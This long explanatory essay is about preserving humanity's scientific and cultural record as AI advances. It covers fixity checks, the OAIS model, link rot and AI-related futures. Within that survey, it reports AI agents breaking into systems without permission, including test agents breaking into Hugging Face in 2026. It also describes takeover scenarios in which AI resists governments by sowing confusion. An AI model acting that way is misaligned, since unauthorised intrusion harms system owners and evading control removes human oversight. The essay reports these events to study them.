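# Preserving humanity's scientific and cultural record through transformative AI

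## What the human record is and what keeping it involves

The human record is everything that carries human knowledge and culture in lasting form: texts, data, software, images, sound and objects, together with whatever a person needs to understand them. It includes clay tablets, orchestral scores, genome databases, lathe manuals and a museum's labeled beetles. Archivists often use "record" more narrowly, for the documents an organization produces in the course of its business.

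Libraries, archives, museums and data centers look after most of the record, and the work never ends. For paper, stone and film, much of the work is keeping a stable object in a well-run room. Digital material needs more attention because it depends on machines and programs that people replace every few years. Digital preservation is the continuing work of keeping such material intact, authentic, readable and available. The Digital Preservation Coalition, a body based in the UK and Ireland that publishes a standard handbook on the subject, distinguishes this from "bit preservation", which means keeping backups, scanning for viruses and copying files to fresh storage. Even when done well, bit preservation can leave a library with files that nobody can use.

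Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would put new strain on efforts to preserve the human record. The institutions that pay for archives may not survive the upheaval. Machine-made text may mix with human writing until no one can tell them apart. Rulers who had secured power for a very long time, a condition known as lock-in, could rewrite their society's past, and a catastrophe could leave survivors cut off from earlier generations' knowledge. Most of these are larger versions of problems archivists already face, so it helps to know how preservation works and fails in ordinary times.

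### What writing leaves out

Some knowledge never enters the record. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who have studied how people learn to make nuclear weapons. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, so they can copy it and pass it on impersonally. Tacit knowledge is what no one has put into that form, and perhaps no one can. It is held by people and by the institutions where they work side by side.

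For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed physicists at laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in early 1970. Anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had managed it from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, and several had tried. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed. They could not see why, and they gave up.

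Collins was careful not to claim that this was impossible. Part of the result can also be explained by scientists deliberately withholding information from their articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it."

A later case helps separate the secrets from the skills. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported that sapphire crystals keep ringing for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, which the Russians put as high as 4 × 10⁸. No one outside Moscow could get above roughly 5 × 10⁷. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a Glasgow group passed 10⁸ only in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two separate weeks with a Russian colleague in their own laboratory.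 They had learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, to save the best vacuum for the final run, and to keep making tiny changes to the set-up for days after they would previously have accepted the result.

Someone could write all of that on one page, but nobody knew it needed writing down. Collins sorts what people learn from each other in such visits into five kinds: tricks that experts conceal or journals have no room for, details that one side does not realize the other is missing, things people can point at but not describe, habits whose importance even the expert has not noticed, and abilities people use without knowing how, like speaking their native language. An archive that interviews and films practitioners can capture a fair amount of the first few kinds but little of the last.

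Even a rich government can lose a technical skill when the people who have it leave and few records remain. A US Government Accountability Office report, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, describes how the country's nuclear weapons agency forgot how to make a classified material that it had produced in the 1980s. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Work on the warhead upgrade stopped while experts searched the old files and relearned the method. Panigrahy's *Can Knowledge be preserved in the long run?* uses a strict definition, under which a society has the knowledge of a technology only if it can build the technology, whatever books it owns. By that definition, archives keep the means of recovering knowledge, but people still have to recover it.

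### Four tests

For the part that does get recorded, preservation requires four things. The bits or the object must survive, and someone must be able to read and understand them, show that they are genuine, and reach them. *Defining Digital Preservation* (2008), a chapter in the American Library Association's technology reports, divides the task into seven goals, but these four are enough to show that preservation can fail at any one of them even if it succeeds at the other three.

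Survival is the most obvious requirement. Suppose a CD of a concert has spent the summer on a car's dashboard. CD players can read the format, the musicians' handwriting on the label shows where the recording came from, and the owner knows where the disc is, but it no longer plays. Preventing this kind of loss requires copying, which digital files allow without any loss, and a way to notice damage in time. Archives detect damage with a hash, a short number computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes, even one comma in a long novel. The archive computes and stores the hash when the file arrives, then computes it again months or years later and compares the two. This comparison is called a fixity check. NDSA's *Fixity Guidance Report* (2014), from an American alliance of preservation organizations, names simple checksums and cryptographic hashes as the usual tools. Both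 detect accidental changes, and cryptographic hashes are also meant to make it impractical for someone to forge a different file with the same number.

A fixity check can reveal damage to a file but not repair it, so the archive still needs a second good copy. The check is also only as reliable as the stored hash, because it can't detect a change if an intruder replaces both the file and its hash.

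A file may survive undamaged and still be impossible to interpret. *Defining Digital Preservation* gives the example of a data file from a pre-election poll that has lost its codebook. The file is intact, its origin is clear and anyone can download it, but no one knows what the pollsters asked or which number stands for which answer. A more familiar problem is a file whose software has disappeared. Panigrahy points out that error-correcting codes can in theory protect data for an enormously long time, but the data need a program to interpret them, the program needs a compiler, the compiler needs hardware, and the manuals for all of it are in a language that will change.

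Archives have two main ways to deal with obsolete file formats. Format migration converts a file from an aging format to a current one, for example from a 1993 version of Microsoft Word to a 2010 version. Emulation leaves the file unchanged and runs the original software inside a program that imitates the old computer. The Digital Preservation Coalition notes that migration can introduce errors and lose information, that emulators need maintenance and often raise software licensing problems, and that formats have gone obsolete less often than archivists once feared. Because a converted file no longer matches the original's hash, good practice is to keep the original and record every conversion.

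That written history is part of a record's provenance: who made it, when, and whose hands it has passed through. Provenance is the main evidence that a record is authentic, meaning that it is what it is presented as and hasn't been altered since someone made it. An authentic document may still be full of lies. Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations* gives a small example of why provenance matters. In 1936 a flood threatened Lowell, Massachusetts, and workers dropped a huge wooden gate that an engineer had hung over the canal in 1850. According to a story the article's writer heard on a tour 25 years ago, the workers found a sledgehammer on the gatehouse wall, with a sign telling them to take it and hit the pin. The story has survived, is easy to follow and is now in print. The flood and the gate are real, but the writer could find no evidence of the hammer or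 the sign.

The last test, reach, is easy to overlook because an item can fail it with nothing visibly wrong. Panigrahy gives the example of a library book on the wrong shelf, which is whole, legible and genuine but effectively lost. A web page is lost in the same way if no link or search result leads to it. Sometimes an archive blocks access on purpose. A "dark archive" holds material that users cannot see until an agreed event occurs, such as a publisher going out of business.

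A record can pass all four tests and still be ignored. Hundreds of stones along Japan's northeastern coast mark past tsunamis, and some carry warnings not to build any lower. According to Scientific American, people mostly ignored them, and the 2011 tsunami killed more than 18,000.

### The OAIS model

Archivists plan this work with terms that came from space agencies, which had large amounts of data to keep but no tradition of keeping it. The agencies' standards body, the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), wrote the reference model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS). It became an international standard in 2002, and the current edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). Brian Lavoie, a researcher at the library organization OCLC, wrote in a guide for the Digital Preservation Coalition that the model had become "almost universally accepted as the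 lingua franca of digital preservation". The word "open" refers to how the committee develops the standard, not to public access to the archives.

An Open Archival Information System (OAIS) is an organization, with its people and systems, that has accepted responsibility for keeping information usable by a particular group. If a research team hands over a set of ocean measurements, the archive accepts the files, gathers their documentation and packages them together for preservation, a stage called ingest. Archival storage holds the package and can retrieve it. When someone asks for the data, the access function finds the package and supplies a copy. Other staff maintain the catalog, manage daily operations and watch for changes in technology that will require action.

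Besides the data and their provenance, hash and identifier, the package includes what CCSDS's *Recommended Practice for an OAIS Reference Model* (2012) calls representation information, which is whatever a reader needs to make sense of the data. For a file of map coordinates, that would be the definition of the character code, the layout of the file, and a note that the numbers are latitudes and longitudes in degrees. But the note is itself data, in some language and format, and may need explaining in turn, so the chain of explanations could go on forever.

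OAIS limits how much an archive must explain by having it choose a designated community, the group of people who should be able to understand the material. The archive can leave out whatever those people already know. Oceanographers do not need an explanation of latitude, for example, but readers without English would need a dictionary and a grammar in a language they can read. CCSDS wants the material to be "independently understandable", meaning that this community can use it without finding the people who made it. ISO's 2025 edition introduces explicit preservation objectives so that archives can test whether they have achieved this.

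Serving a broad community costs an archive more than serving a narrow one, but holdings prepared for today's specialists may not be understandable to anyone else. CCSDS leaves the choice of community to each archive, perhaps in agreement with its funders. It also does not specify a storage method, because OAIS is a conceptual framework rather than a design. Lavoie connects this with the limits on OAIS's impact. OAIS also assumes a working organization, and even an archive with a succession plan depends on another archive being there to receive its holdings.

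### How ancient texts came down, and how most did not

For most of history no such organization existed for long, and the fate of Greek and Roman literature suggests what happens without one. Papyrus and parchment wear out, so before printing a text lasted only if people kept finding it worth copying by hand. A play could be lost through neglect alone, if teachers dropped it from the syllabus or scribes copied only the favorites. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, and seven survive complete.

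Byzantine scribes copied most of the Greek literature that survives, and monks in western Europe copied most of the Latin. Scholars in the Abbasid Caliphate mattered most for medicine, mathematics and philosophy, where their Arabic translation is sometimes the only version left. Scientific American overstates their role when it credits most of what historians know about Greece and Rome to the lucky accident that these scholars obtained scrolls and translated them. All of these people chose what to copy or translate, and most of what they had no use for was lost. By contrast, clay tablets about the business troubles of Ea-nasir, a Babylonian copper merchant, have lasted nearly 4,000 years, though it is hard to imagine that anyone meant to save them.

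Panigrahy distinguishes benign neglect, where people stop making the effort, from malign neglect, where a new government or creed deliberately lets old ideas die. Panigrahy's example of sudden catastrophe is the burning of the Library of Alexandria, supported only by a Wikipedia article. The story is a poor basis for any argument. Traditional accounts blame different culprits centuries apart, from Julius Caesar's soldiers to the Arab conquerors, and a papyrus collection that nobody recopied would have decayed anyway. When fire destroys the only copy of a text, the other copies have usually already been lost to neglect.

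Web pages are also disappearing, and faster. A 2024 Pew Research report, cited by Scientific American, found that more than a third of the web pages that existed a decade earlier were no longer accessible.

### What AI can do by late 2026

AI now affects all four tests, for better and worse. Models can produce fluent text and convincing images in any quantity, which makes human work harder to identify. Later models trained on this output risk model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. ISO already warns archives that information is "more and more easily altered or faked". AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and have broken into systems without permission, so an archive whose copies all rely on the same software is at greater risk than it was a few years ago. AI can also help recover records by transcribing old handwriting and reconstructing the source code of programs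 that survive only in compiled form, and it should make obsolete files easier to open. It also does its own research, including proofs that solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and archives will have to keep those proofs too.

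## Deciding which AI futures to prepare for

An archive cannot prepare for AI in general, because a measure that helps in one future may be useless in another. Engraved metal plates in a dry cave might help the survivors of a collapse, but they would not help a historian show that a photograph from 2024 is real. Before spending money, an archivist needs some idea of who the later reader will be, how long the record must last, what will damage it, and which of the four tests (survival, understanding, authenticity and reach) it will probably fail first.

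### Five futures

The mildest of the futures that worry people is a polluted record. Libraries, courts and universities carry on, but machine-made text and images crowd the places where people used to find human work. Websites that block automated collectors to keep their pages out of AI training data may also block web archives. The record's readers are ordinary historians, judges and engineers. Institutions can hand collections on to one another, so each copy only has to last until someone makes the next. The ability to verify authenticity is probably lost first. A reader in 2060 could open a diary easily but have no way of telling it from an imitation.

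A small group might instead use AI to seize power and keep it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even autocrats have depended on their citizens for labor, taxes and soldiers. If machines supplied all three, rulers would have much less to fear from a population that refused to cooperate, so their rule could last far longer than past dictatorships. Later readers of the record would be the regime's subjects, exiles, or people living after its fall. The regime would restrict access to works first, because removing a work from shelves and search results is easier than hunting down every copy or forging a replacement.

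Displacement is the future in which AI systems, rather than a few people, end up making the decisions while humanity lives on. If this happens gradually, people may lose the ability to understand a record that machines increasingly make and organize. In a sudden takeover, the first problem would be authenticity, because documents from those weeks would be hard to trust afterwards. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, warned in a November lecture that an AI system resisting a government could "create confusion about what is happening". As Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), Christiano thinks a person on the street might not know whether the trouble came from AI, from a government abusing it, or from the companies.

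A collapse leaves survivors without the industry and institutions that keep archives running. Disks may hold their data for years after the power fails, but nobody can read or understand it. Extinction leaves no human readers, so any later reader would be a machine or another species and would share no language with the people who made the records.

| Future | Later reader | How long the record must last | What destroys or distorts it | Test it probably fails first |
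|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted record | Scholars, courts, engineers and the public | Decades per copy, with institutions handing collections on | Machine-made material mixed in, blocked collecting, archives running out of money | Authenticity |
| Seizure of power | Subjects of the regime, exiles, people living after its fall | As long as the regime: decades, centuries or more | Censorship, confiscation, rewriting | Reach |
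| Displacement by AI | People who no longer make the main decisions | For as long as they might regain a say | Culture made for machines, neglect, confusion during a takeover | Understanding if gradual, authenticity if sudden |
| Collapse with survivors | Descendants of survivors, with few specialists | Generations to centuries | No power, networks or staff, then damp, fire and looting | Understanding, for anything digital |
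| Extinction | Another species or machines, if anyone | Possibly millions of years | Decay and geology | Understanding |

The last column is a matter of judgment, and a cyberattack that wiped every copy at once would change the entry in any row. Still, survival does not come first in any row, at least for digital material. Archives already know how to make more backups, but that alone would not be enough in any of these futures.

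### When a collapse becomes permanent

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how AI could do damage on this scale and what would have to fail at each step. They call this a failure-mode analysis, a term from engineering, but they don't score the failures or give a probability of extinction.

An AI system may pursue an objective its designers did not intend, or a person may misuse a system that works as designed. An organization may be careless, or competitors may rush a system into use. The resulting damage spreads because services depend on one another. Electricity supports communications, which support logistics, which supports hospitals and the food supply. Failures can also prolong themselves. If the phones are down, repair crews can't coordinate, so the phones stay down longer. Backup suppliers and emergency procedures can stop the spread if they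 still work under the conditions that caused the original failure.

Even a worldwide disaster of this kind need not be permanent. The paper defines civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilization, and it distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether it can be reversed. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. It is irreversible only if people survive but have permanently lost the means to restore enough capacity for a viable future. Recovery does not require rebuilding today's institutions or technology.

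Humanity could be permanently disempowered without a disaster. People could be numerous and well off, yet have no real influence over where civilization is going and no realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a series of reasonable decisions to delegate could lead to this. An organization may keep physical access to a system and the legal right to switch it off, but lack people who know how to do the work without it. The US nuclear weapons agency, which lost the knowledge needed to make one of its own materials, is a small example of how quickly this can happen. Records of how to run things by hand, and people who practice doing so, would help keep delegation reversible.

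The paper sums up the risk in an equation. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let E be any of the three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Q is the probability of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Archives could help by raising Q. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 equally likely futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity avoids a permanent loss in 8 of those 10. Q is then 0.8, and catastrophes add 2 percentage points to the probability of permanent loss. If stored knowledge led to recovery from one of the other two catastrophes, Q would rise to 0.9 and catastrophes would add only 1 point. The final term covers permanent losses without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, which a vault meant for survivors would not prevent.

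Q can mislead a funder who treats it as a score. Suppose a safety measure prevented five of the eight recoverable catastrophes and one of the two hopeless ones. Three of the remaining four would be recoverable, so Q would fall to 0.75 even though the risk of permanent loss had halved.

How much a surviving library would raise Q is unknown. Sienicki and Sienicki list knowledge alongside surviving populations, infrastructure, institutions and the ability to coordinate, and they note that a society may keep its expertise and equipment but be unable to mobilize them. (The models of collapse and recovery discussed later are meant to be more specific.) They also warn that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. For example, a manual for restarting the power grid would be inaccessible if the only copy were in a data center that had lost power.

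The paper distinguishes recoverable from irreversible collapse, but the table has one row for both because neither archivists nor survivors could tell them apart at the time. Failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Recovery might depend partly on whether usable knowledge survived.

The table also contains two futures that do not fit the paper's three endpoints well. A polluted record is too mild to count as any of them. A seizure of power is hard to classify because the paper leaves open how influence is distributed among people. If ten people rule everyone else forever, humans are still in charge in one sense, but most of humanity is as powerless as it would be under machines.

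### Culture made by and for machines

Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for gradual displacement. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they could not run without people. Once AI does the work more cheaply, that reason disappears, and the results can drift away from what humans want without anyone intending harm.

Their argument about culture is the most relevant to the record. They use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and they treat ideas as competing to spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on. Recipes and crafts spread partly because they helped the people who learned them. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which roughly limited the harm it could do. AI is the first technology that could replace human thought in every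 part of this process, including the choice of what to pass on. Works that AI systems find easy to interpret and transmit might then displace works that are good for people.

The paper's example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models were trained on the resulting text. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, would slip into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The behavior had spread from one model to others through what people published. They accept that the harm was small, and one chatbot personality is weak evidence for a theory of civilization.

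They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, human culture may flourish but still be marginal. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists are producing remarkable work with modern tools while their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human creators would serve niche markets or write increasingly for AI readers, much as people now adjust their videos to suit a recommendation algorithm. In absolute disempowerment, culture develops too fast for people to follow and operates mainly between AI systems.

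Either would change what an archive is for. Greek plays survived because people wanted to copy them, but under displacement, AI systems might make most of the decisions about what to copy. People could also become unable to understand a collection even if every file survived. If AI systems became an archive's designated community, the archive could omit the explanations people need and still follow the OAIS model correctly. Whether AI systems in control would keep human records at all is a separate question.

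Much of this depends on AI continuing to improve and on competition forcing people to adopt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist, but think pressure in one area will undermine resistance in another, as when companies use profits from automation to influence policy and public opinion. They say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. That is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it is weak evidence about how likely the outcome is.

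### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Some predictions about AI concern takeover, others concern mass death, and many are only about what AI will be able to do. People often quote them as if they all described the same danger.

Paul Christiano has made the most alarming recent forecasts of AI takeover. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Wells quotes in *Driverless* (2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it "reasonably likely many people would die", and that even if they did not, humans would lose their self-determination. The subtitle of Wells's article makes a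 stronger claim, that AI will probably kill most of us. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, which is a forecast of capability rather than takeover.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but his *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is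 not going to kill all humans* (2026) warns of many real risks and harms already under way. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the concept of "superintelligence" behind many of these predictions. In Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), he calls it a science-fiction term and says that treating such debates as the main story is very harmful.

The best survey evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports answers given in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put it at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% if progress is slow.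 A bloodless takeover would not count. Given rapid progress, the median expert also saw roughly a 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That is some evidence for taking seizures of power seriously, though most authoritarian governments have not been permanent.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Christiano's, even after allowing for the different questions. One reason may be that the panel answered before July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on AI safety, Christiano thinks the break-in unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not aim to take over completely and did not see humans as obstacles.

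Dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are forecasts of capability alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Company leaders, who have products to sell, expect it much sooner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2026 that AGI was "only a few years out". 80,000 Hours thinks the executives are too optimistic but puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. The panel's dates may be too late, because it expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of 3 to 4 hours with 80% reliability,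 and one passed 3 hours before the survey closed.

A forecast of when AI will reach a given capability suggests how much time archivists have left to collect material under present conditions, but not which future will follow. The polluted record is the future that depends least on settling these disputes, because machines already produce convincing text and images in quantity, which is a problem even for archivists who agree with LeCun about extinction.

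### The all-or-nothing objection

One might object that planning and paying for archives is pointless whether advanced AI goes well or badly. If it goes well, AI will preserve and reconstruct everything far better than today's librarians could. If it goes badly, AI will kill everyone, leaving nobody to read anything.

The objection leaves out four of the five futures. The record can be polluted without superintelligence. In a seizure of power, the AI may do exactly what its owners ask, including hiding the past from everyone else. Displacement and collapse both leave people alive. Anyone defending the objection would have to show that these four futures combined are too unlikely to matter, and the forecasts don't support that. Even Christiano, who is among the most worried, allows for a takeover that people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki also explain that killing everyone is harder than wrecking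 a civilization because people are widely dispersed and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so anyone predicting extinction has to say why none of them would survive.

The argument against preserving a record is stronger for extinction itself, because it is very speculative that anyone would be left to read it. The argument is also partly right about the good outcome, since a very capable AI could probably decode obsolete file formats, index badly cataloged collections and rediscover much lost science. It could still experiment on the sapphire crystals that nobody outside Moscow could get to ring properly, and it could prove lost theorems again.

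But no experiment will recover what a particular person said in 1930, or how a language sounded if its last speaker died before anyone recorded it. Evidence of such things exists only in the traces they left. Information theory expresses the limit in a result called the data-processing inequality. Let X be the lost original, Y everything that survives and bears on it, and Z a reconstruction that depends only on Y. Then

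I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A better AI can get more out of Y, but it can't put more in. If two different plays by Sophocles would have left the same few fragments, no amount of intelligence can determine from the fragments which one he wrote. An AI could write a splendid play that fits them, and without good provenance a later reader might take it for the original.

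The traces include things that nobody can read yet. Researchers have begun to recover text from the carbonized Herculaneum scrolls using X-ray scans and machine learning, long after earlier scholars destroyed some of the scrolls by trying to unroll them. The prospect of better AI is therefore a reason to keep damaged and apparently useless material. Transcribing, translating and cataloging can often wait for better tools if the originals are safe, so it is more urgent to record an elderly machinist or a dying language, or to copy a website that is about to close.

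## Choosing what to save and collecting it in time

An elderly machinist, a dying language and a closing website may all need attention in the same month, and few archives have the staff for all three. Archivists call choosing what to keep "appraisal". Much of it traditionally depends on whether anyone will want the material later, which people predict badly. Nobody in ancient Mesopotamia would have expected later readers to want Ea-nasir's tablets. When time is short, it is easier to ask how many copies exist, how soon they might vanish, and how hard the material would be to recreate.

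### A triage rule

Suppose an item exists in n copies, each copy has a probability q of disappearing in the next year, and the copies fail independently. The chance of losing every copy that year is qⁿ. Let R be the share of the item that nobody could recreate afterwards, and c the cost of collecting it. An archive gets the most for its money by starting with the items that have the highest value of

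qⁿ × R ÷ c.

If q is 10%, an item with one copy has a 10% chance of being lost within the year. A second copy cuts that to 1%, and a third to 0.1%. The second copy removes nine percentage points of risk and the third less than one, so a library that can make one more copy should usually copy something that has only one.

Hardly anyone knows q or R precisely, but rough grades are enough. Counting the copies takes more care. Ten copies on one company's servers should count as one, because a single decision by the company can delete them all. An owner who wants the material gone, such as a government deleting public data, raises q far above its usual level. The formula ignores importance, so taken literally it would give unique spam a high priority. A sensible archive first discards what it is confident nobody will ever want, then applies the rule to the rest.

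| Item | Independent copies | How soon it could vanish | Could anyone recreate it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Very many | Not soon | Much of the text, from its sources, but not the history of edits | Keep an occasional dated snapshot |
| A local newspaper's website | One or two | Any day, if the owner closes or redesigns it | Rarely, since it may hold the only account of a council meeting | Copy it now and ask the publisher for the underlying database |
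| Raw data from a closed laboratory | Often one, on a few drives | Weeks, once someone clears the building | Sometimes, by repeating the experiment, but never for one-off observations | Take the drives and notebooks, and interview the staff |
| Recordings of a language with few speakers | One set of tapes | Years for the tapes, perhaps less for the speakers | No | Digitize now, and ask speakers to translate |

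The recordings come first, unless the laboratory's building is about to be cleared. Australia's National Film and Sound Archive warned in 2015 that most magnetic tape not digitized by 2025 would be lost, because tapes decay and working players are disappearing. The recordings also need to be transcribed and translated before the last speaker dies. Otherwise they will survive, but people won't be able to understand them. Some communities do not want outsiders to hear certain songs or stories, and an archive can respect that by keeping its copy closed.

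Laboratory data disappear faster than most scientists would guess. In 2014 the biologist Timothy Vines and colleagues asked for the data behind 516 biology papers that were between 2 and 22 years old. Where they could find out what had happened to a data set, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% with each year of the paper's age. A rescue team also needs the notebooks, since a table of numbers with no key is as useless as a poll without its codebook. (Some data, such as those on dangerous pathogens, should not go to anyone who asks.)

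English Wikipedia is at little risk of being lost. The foundation that runs it offers the text as a free download, and people all over the world keep copies. Saving a dated snapshot, an unchanged copy from a known date, costs very little. The pages that Wikipedia cites are much more likely to disappear, and many are on sites like the newspaper's.

### How much has already gone

The Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) found that more than a third of decade-old web pages were gone. The researchers randomly sampled 999,989 addresses from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies large parts of the web, with about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023. In October 2023 they tried to visit every one.

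A quarter of the pages no longer worked. Of all the pages checked, 16% had disappeared from sites that were still running, and 9% had been on sites that no longer existed. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were missing, compared with 8% of those from 2023. The researchers also found that 11% of the reference links in 50,000 English Wikipedia articles were dead.

These figures are conservative because Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as missing only if it returned one of nine error codes or no valid response. Their method detects link rot, where an address stops working, but not what *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) calls content drift, where the address works but leads to something different, such as an article that an editor has rewritten without notice.

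Social media posts disappear even faster. Of nearly 5 million tweets that the team collected in spring 2023, 18% were no longer public by mid-June, and half of those disappeared within six days. An archive that collected tweets once a year would miss almost all of the ones that disappear that quickly.

A web page can survive as a copy after its link dies. The most important backup is the Wayback Machine, a free service of the nonprofit Internet Archive, which has been copying web pages since 1996 and holds more than a trillion of them. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study and found that 26% were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of some of these, amounting to 16% of all the addresses, which left about one in ten with neither a live page nor a copy there. Another 18% were still live but had no copy there, so they would join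 that group if their owners took them down. The post's opening summary wrongly gives the rescued share as 15% of dead pages; in its own data, the rescued pages are about that share of all pages.

Dead pages are much less likely to have been saved if they are old. The Wayback Machine had only about two in five of the dead pages from 2013. It had nearly all of those from the last few years, but that is partly an artifact, because the Internet Archive had imported recent Common Crawl collections, the source of Pew's sample.

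Most of this research has the same problem. Researchers can test whether a page has vanished only if they know it existed, and they usually learn that from an archive. Common Crawl had copied every page in Pew's main sample at least once, though often without the images. A study at Old Dominion University drew 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine's index and found about 65% dead, so the Wayback Machine had a copy of every one. These figures leave out pages that no archive ever visited, so the true losses are larger by an unknown amount.

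Most scholarly articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent number meant to keep leading readers to the article when its web address changes, but a DOI does not preserve the article itself. For *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved* (2024), Martin Paul Eve, a professor at Birkbeck, University of London, took up to 1,000 random DOIs from each publisher registered with Crossref, the main body that issues them for journals. He looked for each of the 7,438,037 DOIs in recognized archives such as Portico and CLOCKSS, which keep copies in case a publisher fails.

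Eve checked whether more than 7 million works with DOIs were held in major digital archives. About 58% were in at least one archive, and 28%, more than 2 million, seemed to be in none. Eve excluded the other 14%, mostly because they were too recent or were not journal articles. Only 204 publishers, under 1%, had put more than three-quarters of their material in three or more archives. Roughly a third of publishers showed no adequate preservation.

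The limit of 1,000 per publisher gives a tiny society journal nearly as much weight as Elsevier, so the 28% describes the typical publisher better than the typical article. Many of the unarchived articles are still on the publisher's site or in a university repository. Eve measured how much scholarship may depend on a single owner. This is useful for triage because a small publisher with a few hundred articles is easy to copy and may have no other backup.

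### The fight over the Wayback Machine

News sites can vanish with little warning. Nieman Reports' *Saving the First Draft of History* describes how Mark Graham, director of the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, started emergency captures when VICE announced that it would stop publishing to its site. The Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* now indexes more than 38,000 saved articles, data sets and graphics from FiveThirtyEight, a site known for statistical journalism that Disney deleted. The Archive could rescue material from both sites because it had been copying them for years.

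Many publishers no longer let the Internet Archive's crawlers, the programs that visit and copy web pages, access their sites. Reddit announced a block in 2025, and the New York Times began what it calls "hard blocking" of the crawlers. At the end of the year, the Times also added one of them to its robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks particular crawlers to stay away. A crawler can ignore that request, whereas a hard block refuses the connection.

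Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry from Harvard, first measured the trend in January 2026. Its reporters checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 blocked at least one of four crawlers linked to the Archive. According to the report, as quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, 87% of those sites belonged to USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), the largest newspaper group in the United States. That would be about 210 sites, nearly every paper the company had on the list, so this first count mostly reflects one company's decision.

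By May the practice had spread. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 382 sites in ten countries, 342 of them local. The list now also included papers from McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The count is not directly comparable with the earlier 241, because the reporters searched for more crawlers and checked some sites outside the original database.

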